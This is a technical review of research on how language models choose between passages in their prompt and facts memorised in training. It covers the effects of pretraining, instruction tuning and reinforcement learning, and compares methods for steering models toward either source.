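These experiments show cause and effect, but only in an eight-layer network trained on artificial text. The evidence for real models is correlational. Kim and colleagues tested copies of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining and found that they also preferred context early on and memory later. By the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B answered from memory in 86.8% of conflicts between the two and from context in 5.3%.

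Fouilhé and colleagues, however, found that the same Pythia model gave the context answer to 70% of their questions after a one-sentence false statement. Their questions were different and included facts the model didn't know, and the wording probably matters too. In their tests, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt was in question-and-answer form, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. So pretraining doesn't seem to leave a model with one default for every prompt.

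### Strong facts and consistent facts

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* distinguishes two properties of a fact a model learned in training. Its *strength* is how often the fact appeared in the training text, and its *uniqueness* is how consistently the text stated it. The name of a large country's prime minister is a strong fact but not a unique one, because older documents name other people.

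The study used the Wikipedia page views mentioned earlier as a proxy for strength. For uniqueness, it used the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, with more edits meaning less uniqueness. The correlation between the two measures across 450 questions was −0.002, so they capture different things.

The paper predicts that strength matters only in some situations. If the model sees only a false document, the document's quality should decide the answer. If the model has already given its own answer, strength should decide. If the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction should matter most, and strength should affect how well the model resists the document. The table shows how often models followed the false document for the most obscure third of the facts, then for the most famous third.

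| Model | Document alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 12% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 77% → 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 56% → 27% |

The predictions mostly hold, except for Gemini in the second column and Llama in the first. Some of Llama's resistance may come from absurd test sentences, such as one naming an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The last column uses only about 33 questions per group, so Claude's drop from 12% to 0% is a difference of four answers.

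Page views predicted which facts a document would fail to override, but edit counts did not. The edit result is weak evidence against uniqueness because most of the facts were stable and because the counts cover whole entries. Rand Paul's count, for example, includes changes to any part of his entry, while the question only asks who his father is.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* describes a more direct measure, semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. But *Three Regimes* cites a correlation of only 0.003 between semantic entropy and resistance to context. Uniqueness may still matter, though nobody seems to have a good way to measure it.

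(The errors in Kim and colleagues' biographies are a different kind of inconsistency. They made passages in general less reliable, which favoured memory. Inconsistent statements of one particular fact should weaken the memory of that fact, which would favour context.)

The evidence for the strength of the default is better, but it doesn't hold for every model. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of 31 models, they found the expected effect, with memorised answers more frequent for more common names. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 10.9% of questions about the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% about the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, so they may have stored even the rare countries well, or ordinary word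 frequency may be a poor guide to what was in their training data.

Larger models also tended to rely on memory more, partly because they know more facts. The rank correlation between model size and how often they answered from memory was 0.53.

### Does instruction tuning teach deference?

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests paired with good responses. This may teach models to defer to whatever the user provides, which is how Tang and colleagues explained the asymmetry they found. Kim and colleagues' results for two real models, both tuned on a public collection of instructions called Tulu, support this idea.

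| Model | Memory answers, before → after | Context answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% → 18.3% | 5.3% → 77.7% |
| Olmo-7B | 55.1% → 21.4% | 38.9% → 71.6% |

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning. As Llama 2 7B trained on Tulu, the share of conflicts in which it followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after this decline began. The same rise and fall appeared in Mistral and Pythia models and with two other instruction datasets.

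The two findings are compatible. Kim and colleagues compared only the start and end of tuning, and Llama's 35% at the end is still slightly above its 30% at the start. Tuning can therefore leave a model more reliant on context than it was at the start but less than it was partway through.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the fall in reliance on context. The first is that the models memorised relevant facts during tuning, but reliance still fell on questions about capitals after the researchers removed every example that mentioned a country or capital. The second is that too few examples came with a passage, but reliance also fell when they kept only examples with a passage.

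Their own explanation depends on whether the model needs the passage to answer. Suppose one training example has a passage saying that Emmy loved playing the violin and a question about what instrument Emmy played. The model can't answer without the passage. If another example says the same about Einstein, the model may be able to answer from memory.

Training minimises −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct answer, so the push to raise that answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. With some invented probabilities:

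| | Emmy: *p* | Emmy: push | Einstein: *p* | Einstein: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in tuning | 5% | 0.95 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Later | 98% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.10 |

Early on, examples like Emmy's dominate, and the model learns to read the passage. Once it does that well, most of the remaining training signal comes from examples like Einstein's. The model already associates Einstein with the violin, so it can improve on these examples by attending more to his name and less to the passage. Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal happens in a simplified one-layer model. When they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage, the model's reliance on context barely fell. This is good evidence that such examples cause the larger fall seen when they are kept, at least in models of about 7 billion parameters.

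Comparisons of models before and after tuning give mixed results. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuned models in three families followed a terse false statement less than their untuned versions did. With a coherent false passage, the difference almost disappeared, and both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Because the wording mattered so much, tuning probably didn't simply teach the models to trust context less. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that untuned models generally followed contradicting context at least as much as tuned ones. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed it 18.1% more.

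Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training had opposite effects in different model families. It lowered the rate of memory answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3, but lowered it by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions. The direction could also differ within a family. On questions about book authors, the rate fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 7.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter one.

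These tests left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that the template can change how much a model uses the prompt. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The template also reduced attention to the user's text in all the tuned models they examined. The task involved no conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned in training, but the results suggest that tests without the template may miss part of what tuning does to a chat assistant.

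The content of the tuning data probably explains much of the disagreement. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, reports that models tuned on examples with context rely more on the context they are given and less on memory. Kim and colleagues showed that the reliability of the context in training also matters. They briefly trained their small models a second time on biographies. A model that had preferred memory relied on it less after training on error-free passages, and a model that had preferred context relied on memory more after training on passages with errors, especially for facts it was confident about.

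Deferring to the prompt is also different from deferring to the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the user and another source each endorsed a different wrong answer. When models changed their answer, they usually sided with the source presented as more trustworthy. Li and colleagues found that the post-trained models they tested moved toward documents and away from users, and they suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. They also found that Qwen3 favoured documents more strongly when it reasoned before answering.

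### Rewards for answers the model never gives

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. GRPO, a common method, samples several attempts at the same problem and scores each by its *advantage*, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average reward.

Suppose the correct answer is in the model's memory, but it follows a false document so consistently that it gives the correct answer only once in 1,000 attempts. In a group of 16, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is

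1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

In the other 98.4% of groups, every attempt earns 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0 and the model learns nothing. When one attempt succeeds, the average is 1/16, so that attempt gets an advantage of 15/16 and the others get −1/16 each. The reward can make the rare answer more common only after the model has produced it.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how much this matters using text puzzles simple enough that they could control what the models learned beforehand. In each puzzle, a tool removes an obstacle. A key usually opens a locked chest, but it fails at random one time in five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but the other available tool, such as a hammer, does. The model learns the habit of using the key in training and sees the key's recent failures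 in its context.

If a fraction *ν* of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after *k* failures of the key, is

*π*(*k*) = *ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2^*k*)

With *ν* at 5%, *π* is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the hammer works with probability *π* and the key with probability 0.8(1 − *π*), so the hammer is better once *π* exceeds about 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

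The researchers wrote the whole pretraining corpus themselves, 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched tools with probability *π*(*k*). The models, most with 10.7 million parameters, copied this closely. They gave the hammer 22% after one failure and 56% after two. (Rules that had appeared in fewer games were no easier to abandon. The models changed their behaviour less after each failure on those rules, the opposite of what fact strength would suggest.)

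Reinforcement learning then made the models more decisive. The hammer's share fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching was premature, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Using the key earned most of the rewards, but training didn't simply strengthen that habit.

To make switching to the hammer rare, the researchers mixed in games by a second player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures in the corpus was a switch, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When switches were 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the hammer almost never did.

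In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the other tool either on all nine tested rules (53 runs) or on none (138 runs). In one run, it never tried the other tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, so an action can become more likely without being sampled if the model has succeeded with similar ones.

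### Predicting when training escapes the default

The number that best predicted success was how many groups would contain at least one winning switch. Before training, the researchers calculated the probability *qᵢ* that a single attempt at problem *i* would switch in time and win. If each group has *N* attempts and each problem appears *r* times, the expected number of successful groups is

*D* = Σ *r*[1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)^*N*]

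About one in ten runs learned to switch when *D* was 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. At the 1.6% chance in the earlier example, reaching 35 successful groups would take about 2,200 groups, though the figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method.

Larger groups did worse on the same budget of 102,400 attempts because the budget covered fewer of them. Nine of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the budget covers 400 problems, and only about 20 of those have a changed lock, so there can't be many more than 20 successful groups. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs learned to switch.

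The count also predicted the effect of more training. At the 1-in-232 level, where every run had failed, the researchers tried four and eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with a predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the count suggests that a run would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of success. Restarting from the original model wasted progress. When the budget went to one long run, 9 of 10 models learned to switch. When it was split into eight short runs, only 3 of 10 learned to switch in any of them.

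Changing the learning rate, the optimiser or the size of the model could change how many successful groups a run needed, but the number of these groups remained the best predictor in all 13 versions of the experiment. But the largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the researchers tested only GRPO. They tried to extend the work to OLMo-3-7B, but it couldn't play the game reliably enough to train.

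This asymmetry arises because reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts. Steering can make an answer more likely even if the model has never produced it. For example, a probability of 1 in 1,000 is −6.9 in log-odds, so a steering vector that adds 6.9 would raise it to 50%. Instruction tuning doesn't depend on the model's attempts either, because the examples supply the answer, and its push of 1 − *p* is strongest when the answer is improbable.

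Many defaults are also too weak for sampling to be an obstacle. If a model followed the less favoured source on a third of its attempts at a question, a group of 16 attempts would almost always include that answer. Sampling is a serious obstacle only for questions on which the model nearly always follows one source.

Reinforcement learning could still affect steering indirectly by making a rare answer rarer, so that a later push would have to raise its log-odds by more. In the failed runs, the hammer lost a quarter to a half of its probability, which lowered its log-odds by about 0.3 to 0.7. That is small compared with the 6.9 needed to raise a 1-in-1,000 answer to even odds.

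## How can a model be made to follow a source it does not prefer, and at what cost?

A developer can push a model toward a source it does not prefer by changing its prompt, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, or its activations. With some recent models, a plain instruction in the prompt is enough. The other two methods allow finer control but need more access to the model, and strong pushes damage its answers. The method also affects whether the model is easier to push toward the source it already prefers, even when the models and questions stay the same.

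### Changing the prompt

Instructions can be given to any model, including ones that users can reach only through a company's website. As described earlier, telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge almost stopped it from following false sentences, but the same instruction had much less effect on DeepSeek V3.

A prompt can push a model toward context by attributing the passage to someone. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ConFiQA, a set of questions with altered passages, by putting "Bob said" before each passage and asking for the answer in Bob's opinion. On questions that need one fact, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer rose from 35.3% to 70.4%. On questions that need several facts, where the passage altered more than one, it rose from 12.5% to 30.0%. But the new wording also changes the question, so a model can report Bob's opinion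 correctly and still give a different answer when asked what is true.

Firmer wording doesn't always help. *Task Matters* compared "Try to answer based on" the passage with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" it. Mistral-7B did about equally well with both, but OLMo-7B did much worse with the strict version.

A prompt can also include worked examples that show the model which source to use. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) tested examples that paired a question and a false passage with an answer taken either from the passage or from memory. On NQ-Swap, examples that followed the passage raised Llama 3 8B's rate of passage-based answers from 42.7% to 73.4%, and examples that ignored it raised the rate of memory-based answers from 26.6% to 43.7%. But on MacNoise, examples that followed the passage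 lowered the rate of passage-based answers from 69.4% to 51.8%, and the rate also fell for the other two models tested.

### Amplifying the passage's effect on the scores

**Context-aware decoding** runs the model twice at each step, once with the passage and once without, and amplifies the difference. Tang and colleagues' contrast between a real image and a blank one uses the same idea. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the formula for passages:

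*s′* = *s*(with) + *α*[*s*(with) − *s*(without)]

Here *s* is the model's raw score for a token. Suppose a passage falsely says that the capital of France is Lyon, and only two tokens are possible:

| | Score for Paris | Score for Lyon | Chance of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 4.0 | 0.0 | 98% |
| With the passage (*α* = 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| *α* = 1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5% |
| *α* = −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 90% |
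| *α* = −1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 98% |

The passage lowers the model's score for Paris and raises its score for Lyon, but Paris still scores higher. Amplifying both changes puts Lyon ahead. A negative coefficient counteracts them. At −1 it cancels them completely, so a developer could get the same result by deleting the passage. Below −1, the formula raises the scores of answers the passage made less likely.

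In this example, the passage shifts the log-odds by 3.5 toward Lyon, so the formula adds another 3.5*α* in the same direction. Coefficients of 1 and −1 therefore push equally hard whichever source the model prefers. The network can't resist, because the arithmetic happens after it has produced its scores. If an answer is a single token, any asymmetry in how many answers change must come from how far each question was from switching. (With longer answers, changing the first token also changes the scores of later ones.)

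Shi and colleagues tested only pushing models toward the context. With *α* at 1, LLaMA-30B gave the planted answer to 37.7% of NQ-Swap questions, up from 9.6%. FLAN-T5 had already learned to use passages through instruction tuning and gained much less, with the 11-billion-parameter version rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. When the passages were true, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having been trained on those questions.

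*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) describes CK-PLUG, another decoding method with an adjustable coefficient, and tests it in both directions. CK-PLUG moved Llama 2 7B's average memorization ratio between 14.9% and 70.3%. Whether raising or lowering the ratio was easier depends on where in that range the model started without CK-PLUG.

### Answers that were already right

Amplifying a passage's influence can make a model answer wrongly even when the passage supports the right answer. Tao and Agrawal (*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, 2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon, both without a passage and with one that named Gambon. With context-aware decoding, it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Context-aware decoding raises a token's score according to how much the passage has already raised it, so an answer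 that was likely without the passage may gain less than a wrong one.

Their remedy is a gate that chooses between the two runs at each token. If the passage barely changes the prediction and the model is confident without it, the gate uses the run without the passage. Otherwise it uses the run with the passage, if one token is clearly the most likely in that run. The gate amplifies the difference between the runs only when neither condition holds, which happened for 1% to 2% of tokens. On questions designed to separate helpful passages from unhelpful ones, adding the gate to context-aware decoding raised average accuracy by 26 to 42 percentage points in three models. For one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, they chose the gate's thresholds on the same questions, so its gain of 28 points may be overstated.

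The gate offers little protection against a persuasive false passage. In a smaller check, Llama answered 50 of 100 questions correctly without a passage, 29 with a misleading one, and 31 with a misleading one and the gate. This is expected given the gate's design, because a misleading passage and a helpful correction can both change the prediction a lot.

Context-aware decoding and the gate both need the scores from two runs. Companies often hide these scores, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply either method to GPT-5.2.

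### Borrowing the push from two small models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, get the push from two small models instead. They fine-tuned one to give the wrong answer that a short passage supports, and the other to give the right answer despite a long passage arguing for a wrong one. Their method, CSKS, adds the difference between the two models' scores to those of a large model:

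*s′* = *s*(large) + *α*[*s*(follows passage) − *s*(resists passage)]

The large models were Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and the small models had 8 and 7 billion parameters. Each question had two options: the answer in the passage and the answer the large model had given without the passage. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how often the model chose the passage's answer, with extra weight for conflicts expected to be harder.

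| Push | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Instruction to follow the passage | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| CSKS toward context | 66.7 | 89.3 |
| CSKS toward memory (*α* = −2) | about 22 | about 10 |

Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the difference between a model's outputs with and without the source, did not help Llama. Wang and colleagues think this difference is too small to amplify when a large model is confident in its memory, whereas small models tuned for opposite behaviour differ a lot from each other.

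Without a push, both large models chose the memorised answer slightly more than half the time, so pushing them toward context overrode their preference. Even so, pushing toward context at the same strength as context-aware decoding, presumably 1, changed both models' scores more than pushing toward memory at strength 2. The change was also larger in log-odds, if we treat the scores as rates.

If the model answers with a single token, such as an option's letter, the formula implies that reversing the sign of *α* exactly reverses the change in each question's log-odds. The asymmetry would then have to come from more questions being close enough to switch to context than to memory, rather than from models resisting a push toward memory, as it appears to. The five-question examples earlier illustrated this problem with overall rates.

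Strong pushes in either direction lowered Qwen's performance on other tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.1% at a strength of 2 and to 85.0% at −2. On questions that require combining several facts, it fell from 54.5% to 46.6% at 2 and to 48.0% at −2. At strengths of 1 and −1, accuracy fell by at most two points.

Running three models takes more compute than running one, though small models with 3 billion parameters steered Qwen about as well as those with 7 billion. CSKS can also work without full access to the large model. Wang and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5, where they could see only the five most likely tokens, by adjusting the probabilities of those five. At a strength of 2, GPT-3.5's score on one dataset rose from 56.6 to 94.7. The two-option format probably helped, since both options were likely to be among the five.

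### Editing features inside the model

A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so changing it for one purpose can disturb others. A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that breaks an activation into cleaner parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called **features**, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + …

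Here *b* is a constant vector, each *f* is a feature, and each *z* is the amount of that feature present. Almost all the amounts are zero for any given activation. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

Zhao and colleagues' method, SpARE, uses these features to change which source a model follows:

1. Run the model on conflict prompts and sort them by whether it answered from context or memory.
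2. Find the features whose amounts best predict which source it used.
3. Record the average amount of each context feature in the context answers, and of each memory feature in the memory answers.
4. To push a new prompt toward memory, subtract context features and add memory features. To push it toward context, do the opposite.

The fourth step limits how much SpARE changes each feature. If a context feature averages 5 but is only 3 in the prompt, SpARE subtracts 3. If a memory feature averages 4 and is already 1 in the prompt, SpARE adds 3. A prompt that is already close to the target therefore gets a smaller push. Without these limits, every prompt got the same push and the method hardly worked.

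Both halves of the edit are necessary. When the researchers only subtracted the unwanted source's features, the models gave neither the planted answer nor the remembered one. This fits Farahani and colleagues' finding that stopping a model from copying is easier than making it recall.

### Four methods on the same questions

Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with other methods on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All three models relied on context by default on both datasets, so pushing them toward context reinforced the default, while pushing them toward memory overrode it. The table gives the average gain across the three models, in percentage points. The plain steering vector is ActAdd.

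| Method | NQ-Swap: reinforcing | NQ-Swap: overriding | MacNoise: reinforcing | MacNoise: overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 25.5 | 14.4 | −14.8 | 8.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 17.7 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Plain steering vector | 5.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| SpARE | 30.2 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 14.4 |

With SpARE, reinforcing the model's default gained more than overriding it in all six combinations of model and dataset, and also gained more in log-odds. For Llama 3 on NQ-Swap, the log-odds changed by 1.54 toward context and 0.91 toward memory. With the plain steering vector, overriding gained more in five of the six combinations. The models, questions and defaults were the same for both methods, so a general resistance to being overridden can't explain the difference between them.

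The SpARE result can't distinguish between the two claims about the asymmetry either, because context was always the default source. Missing knowledge may also have contributed to the asymmetry, since pushing a model toward its memory can't recover a fact it never stored.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a version of the check recommended earlier, sorting the NQ-Swap questions by the answer each model gave without a push and counting how many answers each method switched. The methods switched a larger share of memory answers to context than of context answers to memory. Because both kinds of switch override the model's own answer, this supports the claim that context is the easier target. But the comparison left out the plain steering vector, which had gained more toward memory. Models that usually follow context may also have a weaker preference on the questions they answer from memory, which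 would make those answers easier to switch.

Pushing a model toward the source it was already using sometimes made it stop giving that source's answer. SpARE preserved most answers that already came from the intended source. Context-aware decoding preserved answers from the context better than any other method compared, but it lost many answers from memory, even when it was used to push the model toward memory.

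SpARE needs a sparse autoencoder for each layer it edits. Few models have public ones, and the researchers had to train their own for Llama 2. They tested SpARE only on short factual answers.

### Choosing which layers to edit

SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 of Llama 3 8B. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose layers differently. For each layer, they train a small network to compress activations into eight codes, from a set of 32, that separate answers based on the context from answers based on the model's memory. They keep the layers whose codes distinguish the two kinds of answer with an AUC above 88%. This added layers 5, 11 and 12 to SpARE's four.

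Using SpARE's editing method on all seven layers brought the rate of context answers on NQ-Swap to 80.2%, compared with 77.7% for SpARE. The rate of memory answers reached 49.3%, compared with 47.5%. These improvements over SpARE are about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements. The push toward context again gained more than the push toward memory (37.5 points against 22.7), but this isn't independent evidence of an asymmetry, because Zhan and colleagues used the same editing method, model and datasets as SpARE.

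### How far a vector can push

Anand and colleagues' method, ContextFocus, uses a steering vector to push a model toward the context it is given. They average the activations for prompts containing a passage and an instruction to use it, then subtract the average for the questions alone. On NQ-Swap, the full vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of planted answers from 55.5% to 75.4%. A vector built without the instruction raised it only to 67.0%.

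They varied the strength on 1,000 ConFiQA questions. The last column gives the share of outputs with noticeable repetition.

| Strength | Planted answer | Original answer | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

Beyond a strength of 2, the model gave both answers less often. Repetition explains only part of the drop at 3. Some answers were cut short, such as "Brian Nic" for Brian Niccol. In another example, the passage described the first Harry Potter book and the question was about a prophecy in a later one. Llama replied at a strength of 2 that the text contained no prophecy, but at 3 it claimed there was one and then repeated "mother's" over and over.

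ContextFocus also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where a steering strength of 2 raised the share of planted answers from 47.3% to 65.9%. It needs only one run of the model, and answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama took 1.25 seconds on average, compared with 5.00 seconds for a decoding method that needs three runs. Unsteered answers took 1.91 seconds because they were twice as long. Combining the vector with the "Bob said" prompt usually worked better than using the vector alone, but it did worse for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on questions that needed several facts.

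Anand and colleagues report results only for pushing models toward context. In one example, a passage wrongly credits John Williams with the score of *Titanic*. Llama corrected the error without steering but repeated it with steering, and their test counts the repetition as a success.

### When a programming function changes

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested conflicts in code as well as in factual questions. They asked three Llama 3 models to solve Python problems and noted which functions each solution used. They then repeated each problem, stating that one of those functions had been removed from the language and sometimes adding that an identical function with a new name had replaced it. A model that still used the old function was relying on memory.

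Model size had opposite effects for facts and for code. After a plain false statement about a national capital, the 1-billion-parameter model repeated the false answer 47.7% of the time, the 3-billion model 7.6% and the 8-billion model 0.5%. For Olympic winners, which the models knew less well, the rates were 100%, 95.2% and 76.7%. In code, the two larger models followed the new information more often than the smallest one, though all three mostly kept using the old function. Larger models may know more facts but also be better at working around a missing function. Naming a replacement function in the prompt didn't help. Solutions that followed the new information were then less often correct, and the largest model often used both the old and the new function.

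The researchers then added or subtracted a steering vector. They measured success as the share of answers that switched to the target source, out of those that hadn't already followed it. HumanEvalPlus and MBPPPlus are sets of Python problems.

| Task and model size | Default | Switched to memory | Switched to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, 3B | Memory | 21.4% | 23.7% |
| Capitals, 8B | Memory | 20.0% | 1.0% |
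| Olympic winners, 3B | Context | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| Olympic winners, 8B | Context | 3.8% | 24.0% |
| HumanEvalPlus, 3B | Memory | 31.8% | 17.1% |
| HumanEvalPlus, 8B | Memory | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| MBPPPlus, 3B | Memory | 41.2% | 6.0% |
| MBPPPlus, 8B | Memory | 20.0% | 5.7% |

In seven of the eight rows, the model was easier to push toward its default source, and the easier direction changed when the default did. We would expect this if the default determines which direction is easier, but not if context were always the easier target.

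However, the samples behind it are small, since each test used 100 prompts and few of them were exceptions to the default. The larger model's 20.0% on capitals amounts to about one answer in five. A model may also be least certain about the exceptions, so almost any disturbance could return them to the default. Testing random vectors and reporting the results separately for each direction would show how often that happens.

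In the largest model, a vector built from the factual questions worked about as well on code as the vectors built from code, switching 12.6% of answers overall. In the two smaller models, it switched under 3%. The authority direction, by contrast, transferred poorly from colours to materials.

### Comparing the methods

The original test of context-aware decoding and the ContextFocus experiments pushed models only toward context, so they can't show whether one direction is easier. Zhao and colleagues later tested context-aware decoding in both directions. Lou and colleagues' single vector, the two-run attention method and the context-sensitivity knob also work in both directions, but the vector made Llama get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without a conflict.

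Most of the activation results come from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The main exception is ContextFocus, which was tested on Llama-3.1-70B, a model far weaker than the strongest current ones. Users of closed models can usually change only the prompt.

The effects in the table come from different models and tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

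| Method | Access needed | Directions tested | Effect toward context | Effect toward memory | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Prompt | Both, in separate studies | +35 (Llama 3.1 8B, "Bob said") | False sentence followed 6% of the time, down from 98% (GPT-5.5) | Strict wording hurt OLMo-7B |
| Worked examples | Prompt | Both | +25.5 on NQ-Swap, −14.8 on MacNoise | +14.4 and +8.1 | Few existing answers lost |
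| Context-aware decoding | Token scores from two runs | Context only at first, both later | +17.7 and +7.3 | +10.3 and +11.4 | Can replace right answers that the passage supports |
| CSKS | Some token scores, two tuned small models | Both | Score up 28.6 (Llama 3 70B) | Score down 15.9, at twice the strength | MMLU down 3.4 toward context, 1.5 toward memory (Qwen, strength 2) |
| SpARE | Activations, sparse autoencoders | Both | +30.2 and +25.5 | +20.1 and +14.4 | Few existing answers lost |
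| REAL with SpARE's edit | Activations, sparse autoencoders | Both | +37.5 and +23.5 (Llama 3 8B) | +22.7 and +13.6 | Not reported for conflicts |
| ContextFocus | Activations | Context only | +35.6 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not tested | Repetition in 0.2% of outputs at strength 2, 53% at 4 |
| Bae and colleagues' vector | Activations | Both | 10.5% of answers switched (8B, HumanEvalPlus) | 26.1% switched | Not reported |

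## What does the asymmetry mean for keeping models on trusted information?

A model's resistance to leaving its default source protects users when that source is the one people trust, and a light push may then be enough to keep the model on it. Otherwise, the resistance keeps the model on the wrong source. Developers can't always make the trusted source the default, because the same model may need to follow a document in one conversation and its memory in the next. So they need to test any control both toward and away from the default, on the task the model will actually do.

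### When the trusted source is the default

Suppose a model learned in training that a shop accepts returns for 30 days. The shop now accepts them for only 14 days, and its customer-service system puts the current policy in the prompt. This policy is the trusted source, and the model probably follows it by default, since the models in *Three Regimes* usually followed a one-sentence document when nobody told them otherwise. A short instruction to use the policy may be all the developer needs. If the default is as hard to override as Tang and colleagues suggest, an accidental push toward the old 30-day rule would do little harm.

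Models don't always follow current documents, though. When Bae and colleagues told Llama models that a Python function no longer existed, the models mostly kept using it. This was also a conflict between new information and an outdated memory, but here the models defaulted to their memory rather than the trusted source.

### When the trusted source is not the default

Suppose the same model looks up a drug and finds a page that lists a dose ten times too high. The model learned the correct dose in training, so its memory is the source to trust, but it still favors the context by default. An instruction to use its own knowledge might fix this, as it largely did for GPT-5.5, though it had much less effect on DeepSeek V3. But the developer can't use that instruction everywhere, because it would also make the shop's assistant return to the 30-day rule.

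A constant push toward either source involves the same trade-off. Take GPT-4o's ClashEval rates for true documents that contradicted a wrong answer and false documents that contradicted a right one, and suppose a push adds or subtracts 1 in log-odds:

| | No push | Toward documents | Toward memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| True documents followed | 90.3% | 96.2% | 77.4% |
| False documents followed | 60.8% | 80.8% | 36.3% |

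The push toward documents gains 5.9 right answers for every 100 true documents and adds 20.0 wrong ones for every 100 false documents, so it helps only if true documents outnumber false ones by more than about 3.4 to 1. The push toward memory helps only if that ratio is below about 1.9 to 1. Between those ratios, the model does best without either push. These thresholds assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If following a false dose is ten times as bad as missing a true one, the push toward documents needs a ratio of about 34 to 1.

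### A ranking of sources that repetition can reverse

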